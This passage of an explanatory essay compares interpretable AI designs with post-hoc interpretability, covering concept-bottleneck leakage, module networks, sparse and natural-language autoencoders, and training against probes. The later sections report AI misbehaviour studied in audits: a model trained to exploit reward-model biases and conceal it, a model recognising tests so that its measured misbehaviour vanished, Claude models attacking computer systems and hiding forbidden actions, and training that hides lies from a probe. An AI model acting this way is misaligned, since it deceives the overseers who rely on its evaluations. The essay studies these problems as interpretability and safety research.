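| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 6.0 |
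| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 24.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 19.1 |

The six models average 57.8, and Steerling scores about 11% lower, close to the company's figure of 10%. That is a respectable result for a model with so much less compute. But the average includes two older models that Steerling outscores. The other four score at least 17 points higher than Steerling on MMLU and at least twice as high in mathematics.

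Factors other than the concept layer contributed to this gap. Steerling's first training run included little mathematics, and hiding too many tokens late in the run lowered its MMLU score. Later training repaired some of the damage. The other models also learned from different data, so the comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but it doesn't show how much better the model would be without one.

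### Other designs

Most other readable designs have little or no evidence at scale, according to the survey by Gao and colleagues. Codebook features, for example, replace a network's internal vectors with combinations of entries from a learned list. This method doesn't require people to label concepts, but the published results cover only fairly small language models and a few tasks.

The Kolmogorov–Arnold network is the survey's clearest example of a transparent design whose drawbacks grow with scale. It has a learned curve on every connection, where an ordinary network has a single weight. A person can plot each curve and sometimes replace it with a short formula. But Hou and colleagues, cited in the survey, found in 2025 that these networks were slow and hard to train, and often did worse than ordinary ones as the network or the number of inputs grew.

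At the other extreme, some interpretability may be possible with almost no loss of performance. *Individual Parameters* cites a 2022 method that changes the function each neuron applies to its input. The change increased the number of neurons that responded to a single recognisable concept, without making the model worse at language modelling. This made individual neurons easier to label but left the connections between them dense.

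These results suggest that the penalty for transparency depends on the design and on how much of the computation people want to be able to read. If the penalty grows with scale for one design, that is only weak evidence that it will grow for another.

### An experiment that could settle it

The most obvious missing experiment is to train a copy of Steerling without the concept layer, on the same data and in the same way. It would give the first direct comparison at a scale where the concept layer is only a small part of the model. Steerling's main training run took about 21 days on 320 Nvidia A100 processors, which a large laboratory could afford.

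To find a trend, researchers would need matched pairs of transparent and ordinary models at several scales. They could use five levels of compute, each ten times the one before, and tune both designs equally hard. The concept layer would take up the same share of every transparent model, so that it did not handicap the smallest ones. For each transparent model, the researchers would find how much compute the ordinary design needed to reach the same loss, then divide the transparent model's compute by that amount to get k.

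They would also have to keep readability constant, because a design could keep k low by becoming harder to understand as it grew. People outside the company or laboratory could test this by giving readers only the explanation of a model and asking them to predict its behaviour on new inputs, much as OpenAI's researchers predicted that long lists would cause errors. A larger model would count only if readers could predict its behaviour as well as they predicted the behaviour of the smaller ones.

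For weight-sparse models, the researchers would record both the number of useful arithmetic operations and the time on the chip. If k stayed flat when measured in operations but rose when measured in time, the hardware would be causing the growth.

The loss would have to be measured precisely, because with α = 0.06 a 1% error changes k by about 18%. Several runs of each model would help. But the five levels span a 10,000-fold increase in compute, and an exponent lower by 0.01 would make k more than four times as large over that range, which should be easy to see.

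## Do the parts of a structured model keep their intended meaning?

A readable design is worthwhile only if its labels are accurate. People choose the label for a concept or module, but training determines what that part computes. If training lowers the loss by making the part compute something else, the label becomes wrong. A wrong label could be worse than none, because people would mistakenly believe they understood the model.

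### One question in a module network

Neural module networks apply the methods of semantic parsing to pictures. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, used a parser to turn each question into a plan, then assembled a neural network from reusable parts, or modules, to carry it out. Most of the modules produce heat maps, which are grids of numbers with high values wherever the module has found something. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the steps are:

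1. `attend[red]` takes the image and marks the red things.
2. `attend[circle]` takes the image and marks the circles.
3. `re-attend[above]` takes the map of circles and shifts the high values upwards.
4. `combine[and]` keeps only the places that are high in both the red map and the shifted map.
5. `measure[is]` checks whether anything is left and answers "yes" or "no".

Like a lexicon entry, `attend[red]` can be reused in any question about red things. The module network correctly answered 90.6% of a set of artificial questions about coloured shapes. A recurrent network without modules scored 65.3%, barely more than the 63.0% from always giving the most common answer. When the researchers left the longest questions out of training, the module network still answered 89.7% of them correctly.

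An older semantic parser could have followed the same plan, but with fixed definitions of its logical operations, whereas here nobody defines "and" or "above". The modules learn only from whether the final answer is right. Andreas and colleagues call the labels "a notational convenience", because `combine[and]` could just as well learn to compute "or". In the examples they showed, the modules did what their names suggested.

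The modules alone scored 42.7% on questions about real photographs. Accuracy rose to 54.8% when the researchers combined the modules' answer with that of a recurrent network that read only the question. That network could guess that a bear was brown without using the photograph, so someone who examined only the modules would miss part of the reason for the answer.

### Right answers from the wrong steps

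Five years later, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked systematically whether modules did their jobs. In one task, the network had to decide whether a sentence was true of a pair of photographs. "All the dogs are black" became

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The network should count the dogs, count the black dogs and compare the two numbers. For 536 examples, people drew boxes around the objects that each module should have selected. The researchers used an F1 score to measure how well the modules' selections matched these boxes. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could select only from boxes that another program had proposed.

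The basic module network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary transformer it was built on. But its modules scored only 0.11. For one picture, the network gave the right answer even though `find[dogs]` did part of the filtering meant for `filter[black]` and so missed a dog that wasn't black.

Subramanian and colleagues made three changes:

- The original counting module could see the picture, so it could do the finding itself. They replaced it with one that had fewer than 300 weights and saw only the boxes and their probabilities.
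- In "red car", a transformer's vector for "car" already contains information about "red", so `find[car]` may find only red cars and leave `filter[red]` with nothing to do. They hid the other words from each module.
- They gave `find` and `filter` extra supervision, by first training them on another set of pictures in which people had labelled the objects.

| Version | Sentences judged correctly | Module score (F1) |
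|---|---|---|
| Original counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Restricted counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted counting, extra supervision | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| All three changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The full repair lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and raised the modules' scores only about halfway to the ceiling. A label's reliability also depended on the object. The `find` module scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins.

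On questions about written passages, supervising the modules that find numbers and dates made the modules as a whole more faithful on average, and the F1 score for answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The extra supervision also helped with unfamiliar questions. When the network was trained on questions about "maximum" and "greater than" and tested on "minimum" and "less than", it raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. With photographs, by contrast, the least faithful network tended to generalise best. So developers can't rely on competition for accuracy to make modules faithful.

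A shortcut can undo some of the benefit. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a module that answered directly from the passage, without intermediate steps. It raised the score by 2.7 points but made the other modules less faithful, partly because they weren't trained whenever the network used the shortcut.

These networks are small by current standards, but they had trouble for the same reason semantic parsers did. Their training data contained the answers but not the steps. A larger network trained only on answers could also divide up the work in its own way.

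### Trees that networks choose for themselves

A network can also learn to build parse trees without being given a grammar. It learns which words to combine first by training on the final task. Some of these networks did better than ones that used ordinary parse trees, which raised the possibility that they had learned a better grammar.

Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, rebuilt two such networks and trained them on textual entailment. The stronger one reached 69.5% accuracy on a varied set of sentence pairs, compared with 68.1% for a closely matched network trained to produce conventional parse trees and 69.1% for a plain recurrent network.

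The stronger network's trees bore little resemblance to grammatical structure. They scored 19.0 out of 100 for agreement with trees that linguists had drawn for newspaper text, slightly below random trees at 21.3. When the researchers trained the network five times, trees from different runs had an average agreement of 49.9, compared with 32.6 for random trees and about 70 for networks trained to parse. The network joined the first two words in 77% of sentences, producing units like "Kings frequently". It handled negation fairly regularly by joining "not" to the next word, but this produces the unit "not at" in a sentence containing "not at all".

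The weaker network's structures agreed far more closely between runs, with a score of 98.5 in one version. But the network had just learned to add one word at a time from left to right, as a plain recurrent network does, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a structure means anything.

The trees faithfully show the order in which the network combined the words, but a unit in the tree is not necessarily a unit of meaning. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees may help simply because each word passes through fewer steps. Shi and colleagues later made a similar argument for balanced trees.

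### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottlenecks give people more control over the parts, because training includes the right value for each one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade arthritis from knee x-rays and to identify birds. One half of the network turns the image into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs" or "black wings". The other half sees only those scores and gives the grade or species. When both halves train together, they minimise

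task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The halves can also train separately.

The bottleneck did little harm to accuracy. On x-rays graded for severity from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.418 for the jointly trained model and 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, the jointly trained model got 19.9% wrong and the standard one 17.5%. A doctor can also correct a concept and see how the grade changes. In a simulation, correcting two concepts reduced the error on x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

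With λ = 0.01, though, the x-ray model's predictions got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues gave it the true concept values. It had evidently learned to use its concept scores for something other than what the doctors meant by them.

### How a score can carry extra information

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain the problem with cats and dogs. Suppose that the only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concepts can't tell them apart. But the scores are numbers between 0 and 1, and a network might learn to use them like this (the numbers are invented):

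| | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | "cat" |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | "dog" |

Any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", so a reader sees "fur: yes, tail: yes" for both animals. Every concept and answer is correct, but the explanation leaves out the exact scores, which are all that distinguished the two animals. Researchers call this hidden use of the scores leakage.

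Raising λ doesn't reliably prevent it. The usual concept loss for a concept that is present is −ln(score), so scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give a total concept loss of 0.62, compared with 0.21 if both were 0.9. But the task loss falls from 0.69, the loss from guessing between two animals, to almost nothing. The network could also use scores of 0.91 and 0.89, which would raise the concept loss by only about 0.0001, and have the output layer multiply the difference by 400. A larger λ would make the signal smaller without removing it.

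Leakage can also make accurate corrections harmful. If someone notices the dog's low score for fur and changes it from 0.6 to 1, fur minus tail becomes 0.1 and the answer wrongly changes to "cat".

### Leakage in trained models

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained x-ray models with only one concept each. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had lower errors, between 0.44 and 0.50, so each model's single concept score must have carried information beyond the concept itself. Margeloiu and colleagues thought that training the two halves of each model independently might avoid this, since training would then not reward the first half for passing on anything else.

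But leakage can occur even when training doesn't reward it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the right answer was always "no". They then froze this network and trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. If the scores had carried only their intended meaning, the second network would have been right about half the time, but it got 69%. The "is 4" score depends on how much an image looks like a 4, which varies among the other digits. A 9, for example, usually looks more like a 4 than a 0 does.

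Mahinpei and colleagues also tried giving the network a spare, unlabelled slot for a concept that was missing from its list. The slot did not consistently come to represent the missing concept, and the labelled scores still leaked information.

Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal any of this. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model's score for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, which the model used to predict that a person was male. This can happen because training requires each part to contain its concept but does not forbid it from containing anything else, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out. In the worst case, a part could encode the entire image and still satisfy the requirement.

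### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to round each score to "yes" or "no" before passing it to the second half of the network, so that 0.6 and 0.9 both become "yes". In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy on deliberately uninformative concepts back down to about 50%, the level expected for such concepts.

However, rounding does not make a concept relevant to the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports that in ordinary bottlenecks with enough random concepts, the scores very probably keep all the information needed to tell the classes apart. High accuracy from a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that their meanings matter.

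Preventing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. A model with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid that added 500 unnamed numbers to the same 22 concepts identified 73.3%.

Corrections often have no effect on hybrids of this kind, because the second half can get the information it needs from the unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this by adding a loss term that trains the model to give the right answer when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. The hybrid then responded well to corrections. For each species, its five most important inputs included an average of 4.3 of the five that the model with little leakage relied on. Two training runs of that model overlapped about as much.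 Without the extra term, the hybrid's overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model.

That is a good argument for a doctor who wants to correct a model's mistakes, but it is less convincing for a safety case. When a needed concept is missing, a strict bottleneck gets the species wrong and people notice, while the hybrid gets it right for reasons that nobody can read. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but does not try to answer them.

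Havasi and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their model rounds the named concepts and puts everything else in a separate side channel, which its users can turn off when the concepts have to explain the whole decision. It also predicts the concepts one after another, so that finding "fur" can rule out "scales". They report that this makes rounded models competitive with leaky ones. They also estimate how much of the relevant information is in the named concepts:

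completeness = (information about the answer in the concepts) / (information about the answer in the concepts and the image together)

A score of 1 means that the side channel adds nothing. Almudévar and colleagues propose a different remedy, a penalty on any part whose value can't be predicted from its true concept. In the example, the penalty would push the cat's and dog's fur scores towards the same number.

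### Readable parts in language models

Anthropic met a similar problem in 2022 with softmax linear units, a change to the function that each neuron in a language model applies to its input. The new function multiplies each value by its share in a competition with the others:

output = x × softmax(x)

For four neurons with values 4, 1, 4 and 1, the outputs are about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. Small values are reduced almost to zero, which discourages spreading a feature thinly over many neurons. More neurons looked readable, and the model performed about as well as before. But it needed an extra step that rescaled the outputs, and this step could amplify the small values again. Some features therefore seemed to have moved into small values spread over many neurons, where they were harder to see than before.

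Newer designs add explicit protection against some kinds of leakage. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes CB-LLM, a 2025 language model with a concept layer and an unnamed side channel. Its training uses an adversary to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel. That should make corrections more effective, but the cats and dogs example has the opposite problem, in which a named score contains unnamed information.

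These difficulties also occur in language models. Late in Steerling-8B's training, its named and unnamed concepts began to overlap more, as the previous section described.

### Enforced and encouraged structure

The rules of a classical semantic parser could not drift in this way, because the computer executed them as written. Training never changed the definition of ∧ ("and"), so the symbol could not gradually come to mean "or".

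A parser could still choose the wrong formula, such as the one for the state with the highest mountain. But that formula would accurately describe what the computer did, so a person could find the mistake by reading it. Reading the plan could not reveal the unfaithful modules' errors.

*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay on readable designs, distinguishes constraints that the architecture enforces from penalties that only encourage a certain structure. A network can satisfy a penalty on easy inputs and process hard ones in whatever way works best. The essay considers architectural constraints a much stronger guarantee. They are, but usually only of a model's form:

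| Design | Enforced | Encouraged or only hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Classical semantic parser | What each logical operation does | That learned word entries match English |
| Module network | Which modules run, and in what order | That each module does what its name suggests |
| Network that chooses its own trees | That words combine in a tree | That the tree follows grammar |
| Concept bottleneck | That the answer depends only on the concept scores | That a score contains only its concept |
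| Bottleneck with rounded scores | That each concept passes on only "yes" or "no" | That the "yes" is there for the right reason |
| Weight-sparse network | How many connections there are | That people can understand what they do |

Ensuring that a part also keeps its intended meaning requires either having it run fixed code or using a channel so narrow that it can carry only the intended information. The restricted counting module and the rounded scores are steps toward this, but both made the models less accurate.

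When a part's intended meaning is only encouraged, not guaranteed, it has to be tested. The most informative test is to choose two images that should have the same value for a concept, swap the scores the network gave them for it, and see whether either answer changes. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so swapping their scores for these concepts should make no difference, but in the example it changes the network's answer from cat to dog.

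Swapping scores is a better test than replacing them with 0 or 1. A network may react badly to extreme values only because they did not occur in training, whereas swapped scores are ones the network itself produced. For a module network, researchers could swap the outputs of `find[dogs]` between two sentences about the same photograph, such as "All the dogs are black" and "All the dogs are asleep". The dogs are the same, so neither answer should change.

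Researchers would also have to turn off any side channel and measure the remaining accuracy, since a model could pass the swapping test while doing most of its reasoning through unnamed numbers. They would need to test unusual inputs as well as familiar ones, because a label that is accurate for dogs may not be accurate for safety pins. Even then, passing these tests would cover only the inputs they tried, whereas an enforced constraint holds for every input.

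## Can analysing trained models supply the transparency instead?

If people could interpret ordinary models after training, nobody would have to give up performance for an interpretable design. Linguistics gives some reason to think this is possible. Language models trained on plain text contained a good deal of grammar that nobody had built in, and computational linguists found a way to extract it.

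### Grammar that nobody built in

BERT learned from text without parse trees, but Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for trees in its internal vectors. Their trees link each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog that chased the cat barked", "dog" links to "barked", "chased" to "dog", and "cat" to "chased". So "cat" and "barked" are neighbours in the sentence but three links apart in the tree.

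The structural probe is a single table of numbers, B, that rotates and stretches BERT's vectors. Training adjusts B, but not BERT, until the distances between words match the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

Here hᵢ is BERT's vector for word i. For a new sentence, the probe measures the distance between every pair of words and draws the tree that joins them all with the shortest total length. On newspaper text, it recovered about 80% of the links in the standard trees, compared with about half when each word is simply linked to the next. The probe was too simple to do the parsing by itself. A large network trained on the same examples might have learned to parse, so its success would have revealed little about BERT.

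Still, like any probe, this one may find a tree that BERT never uses to predict words. To test whether a model uses the tree, researchers have to alter the model's vectors so that the probe finds a different tree, then check whether the model's predictions change to match.

Hewitt and Manning could train their probe because linguists had already drawn syntax trees for tens of thousands of sentences. Nobody has a similar collection of examples of dangerous goals that arose by accident in training, so safety auditors also need methods that can find things nobody has labelled.

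### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder, mentioned in the first section, is one such method. Each of its features is a learned direction d with a strength f, and together they approximate an internal vector h:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...

Training penalises the total strength, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one vector. Someone then names each feature by looking at the passages where it is active. A large model can have millions of features, far too many to name by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system in which language models write the names. Steerling's developers chose its concepts before training the model, whereas these features are named after training, so nothing in training makes a feature match its name.

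Researchers quickly extended the method to large models. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's researchers applied it to a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. Some of the features they found in Sonnet seemed relevant to safety. By March 2025 they were tracing some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to produce its answers.

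Results on practical tasks were worse. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind update on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) titled "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar disappointment at Anthropic, in an auditing test. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

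An AI agent then had to find out what was wrong with the model. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agent succeed. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, which would have explained both the chocolate and the model's other faults.

Anthropic has not abandoned the method. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant.

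### The pragmatic turn

In August 2025 Potts, who had come to interpretability from formal semantics, assessed the main complaints about interpretability research. He rejected the claim that the bitter lesson dooms it, for the reason given earlier. He also doubted that networks are too complex to understand, because people designed and built them, and biologists persist in studying far less convenient systems.

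On safety, though, Potts wrote, "I still don't have a success story to point to". His example is GPT-4o, which began to flatter users excessively in 2025. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now, but would also invest seriously in interpretability because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

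That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and would instead work directly on safety problems, measuring its progress by experiment. Their main example was an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, perhaps only because it could recognise a test.

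Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal vectors while it runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain how auditors made such a vector for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6:

v = (internal vector when the prompt mentions a test) − (internal vector for a matched prompt that doesn't)

Subtracting v makes the model process a test more as if it were a real situation. When the researchers did this to Sonnet 4.5, some of the misbehaviour reappeared, and they did not have to understand the rest of the model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named the case as an important influence.

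Simple probes have also become useful again. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal when models get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal as the model runs.

One critic of the pragmatic turn, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be used. Another points out that looking inside a model takes extra work. If projects have to beat simple methods that don't look inside, the ones that survive will be those that raised a score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

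Potts gives an example that helps the critics. Researchers trying to understand transformers discovered induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The discovery later led to better designs for a different type of network. But a developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model can't wait for such discoveries.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also favours new ways of describing what models do at other levels of detail. One reason for the change is the need to explain why Claude models have attacked real computer systems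 and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Another reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves far more problems without writing out its reasoning than its predecessors did. Written-out reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

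So the need to look inside models is growing while two leading teams have stopped making full understanding their main goal. Neither change proves that full understanding is impossible, but it was the goal that would have made readable designs unnecessary. The new work is closer to the modest aim that Greenblatt defended, which is to catch a model in a particular kind of bad behaviour. Leo Gao still argues for pursuing full understanding, and OpenAI's weight-sparse models are part of that effort.

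### Training models to explain other models

Interpretability has always needed a lot of human labour. Even the simple circuits in OpenAI's sparse models took a researcher about a day each. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant to do the work, using a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting that model's behaviour from its vectors. The assistant would have to pass what it learned through a channel that people can read. In one design, an encoder reduces the vectors to a short list of concepts, and a decoder that sees only this list answers questions about the model.

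This turns interpretation into a scaling problem, because more data and computing power should make the assistant better. Interpretation could then benefit from the same trend that let other methods overtake the grammars. Transluce's *Research* page describes a program to train such assistants, and in November 2026 the organisation published scaling laws for predicting how further training will change a model.

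Training data is a problem here, as it was for semantic parsers. An assistant needs examples of vectors paired with correct descriptions, but nobody knows what most vectors represent. *LatentQA* addresses this by generating approximate labels. For example, researchers can ask a model to invent a paradox about quantum mechanics, take a vector from the conversation, and use the request to write a question and answer about the vector. The method works only for properties that researchers already know how to produce.

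A natural language autoencoder, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, doesn't need labels. It works like this:

1. A copy of the model, the verbaliser V, receives one internal vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. Another copy, the reconstructor R, receives only these paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector.
3. Training rewards both for making the error ‖h − R(V(h))‖² small.

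Before this, both copies practise on another Claude model's summaries of text. Without this practice, some runs produced garbled text, although the reconstructions still improved. The usual measure of success is the share of the variation between vectors that the reconstructions capture. This share was 0.3 to 0.4 after practice and then rose to 0.6 to 0.8, so even the best descriptions left out about a fifth of the variation.

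This has the same weakness as training a parser on answers alone, because a misleading description can still lead to the right vector. The two copies could also develop a private code, like the leakage in concept bottlenecks. To test for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

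The descriptions can also predict what a model will do. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description from the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and used the difference to steer the model, which tended to rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the completions made little sense.

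### From a toy poem to an audit

The method helped researchers trace a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6 before its release. These versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before the question mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated some training questions into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples. This is closer to the success story Potts was looking for than the GPT-4o case, because looking inside the model led people to the cause, although a language mix-up is not a dangerous goal.

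In the test with the invented Oxford study, agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing the training data. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the study. The autoencoder had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some information about the study.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They sampled 50 positions from each response and searched the descriptions for references to testing. In ten of 16 sets of tests, they found such references for more than 5% of responses, compared with 4% in ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those ten sets, the model had never mentioned a test in writing. But in one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the suspicion of being tested appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's writing.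 The sample had probably missed the relevant passages, though even descriptions from positions right beside them did not mention the suspicion.

False statements are a bigger problem. The descriptions often contain invented details, and more training did not make this less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Researchers can compare claims about the text with the text, but they have no such check for claims about the model's internal processing. The verbaliser might also infer something that the vector doesn't contain. Rudin objected to explaining one opaque model with another, and a similar objection applies here because the verbaliser is as opaque as the model it describes.

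Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, especially those that recur at several positions, and confirm them by other means. They also raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For instance, a model may contain a secret trigger for bad behaviour that it can't describe.

The method also becomes impractical for conversations longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a conversation of that length means generating about five million. Transcripts of AI agents' work are often much longer. A probe needs only a small calculation at each position, but it can detect only what someone trained it to look for.

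### Feeding interpretability back into training

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the example is a model that trains on arithmetic problems solved in the style of a pirate. It gets better at arithmetic, but it also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how much a training example affects each feature. With g for the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model's internal vector, the estimate for feature i is

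average over the text of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

A person, or a language model with written instructions, could then keep the changes related to arithmetic and discard the pirate talk. Goodfire calls this approach intentional design. It is partly post hoc and partly by design, because people don't choose the model's structure but do influence what it learns in training. Goodfire argues that the approach is consistent with the bitter lesson, because nobody writes knowledge into the network by hand and extra computation is used to get more from each example.

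The standard objection is that training on an interpretability signal makes the signal unreliable. Suppose a probe for lying computes w · h from the internal vector h, and training penalises high readings. The quickest way to lower the reading is to move h in the direction opposite to w. This works even if the model keeps lying, and the information about the lie can move to directions that the probe doesn't measure, so the probe would no longer detect it.

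Goodfire has seen something similar. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns to represent the same thing another way. The company reports better results from a different method, which it used to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). It ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the readings as a reward for the version in training. Because the copy was frozen, the version in training could change the readings only by changing what it wrote. After billions of tokens of training, the probe still worked, even on the newly trained version.

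That answers the simplest form of the objection. It is less reassuring about deception, since a model could still learn to write lies that the frozen copy does not detect. One critic of Goodfire argues more broadly that choosing which changes to keep is safe only if people can interpret all of them. Otherwise, the training pressure shifts to the parts that nobody understands. A sparse autoencoder always leaves such a part, because its sum only approximates the original vector.

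Goodfire suggests keeping some tools out of training and using them only for the final check before release. These tools can be slow and thorough, as learned interpreters are, whereas tools used during training must need little compute. The company admits that its tools may rely on the same assumptions about how networks store information, which would make the check less independent.

Byrnes accepts the objection in full for language models but not for every possible AI. He thinks human compassion works by a kind of interpretability in training. People feel bad when they merely *believe* that a distant friend is suffering, so the reward system must respond to something inside the brain's learned model of the world. Yet compassion usually lasts. He thinks this is because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs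 that triggered it, so there is no direct pressure to hide the friend's suffering from the reward system.

Byrnes concedes that if such a system happened to deceive someone without setting off the alarm, the reward would make it more likely to do so again. He claims only that the idea is not obviously doomed and deserves more research. Ordinary models still couldn't be trained this way safely, because they have no known division between beliefs and desires. Someone would have to build that division into the architecture or find a way to train it, which brings back the problem of designing structure in advance.

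### How good would the tools have to be?

The most useful test for learned interpreters would be a larger and more adversarial version of the test in the Oxford study. An outside team would train several hundred models with hidden goals or secret triggers of kinds the interpreter's developers had never seen, and mix them with normal models. The team would train some of the faulty models further to evade the interpreter. The auditors would have no access to the training data. By the rule from the section on safety, finding the fault in all of 300 such models would give 95% confidence that the interpreter misses fewer than about 1% of similar ones. The auditors would use the normal models to measure how often the interpreter raises false alarms.

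The team would repeat this with larger models. If the miss rate stayed low while the interpreter used a constant share of the computing budget, interpretation would be keeping up with model size. Deliberately planted goals may be easier to find than accidental ones, so developers should also run the interpreter on old models whose misbehaviour was discovered only later, to see whether it would have detected the problem sooner.

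Intentional design needs a different test. After training a model against a probe for lying, researchers would collect new examples of the model lying and telling the truth, and train a fresh probe on them. If the fresh probe detected lies that the original one missed, training would have hidden the lies instead of removing them. The researchers would then increase the training pressure to see when this began.

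Auditors would need to search for the same planted faults in an ordinary model and a readable one of equal ability to settle the choice between these methods and readable designs. If they found as many faults in the ordinary model as in the readable one, and the interpreter cost less than the extra compute for the readable design, there would be little reason to build the readable model.

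## Who has paid for structured and interpretable systems?

Even if readable models were the best way to find hidden faults, somebody would have to pay for them. Governments paid for most of the early work on structured language systems, and a few companies tried to sell the results. What these buyers expected to get helps explain why they stopped paying.

### Machine translation and the price of a word

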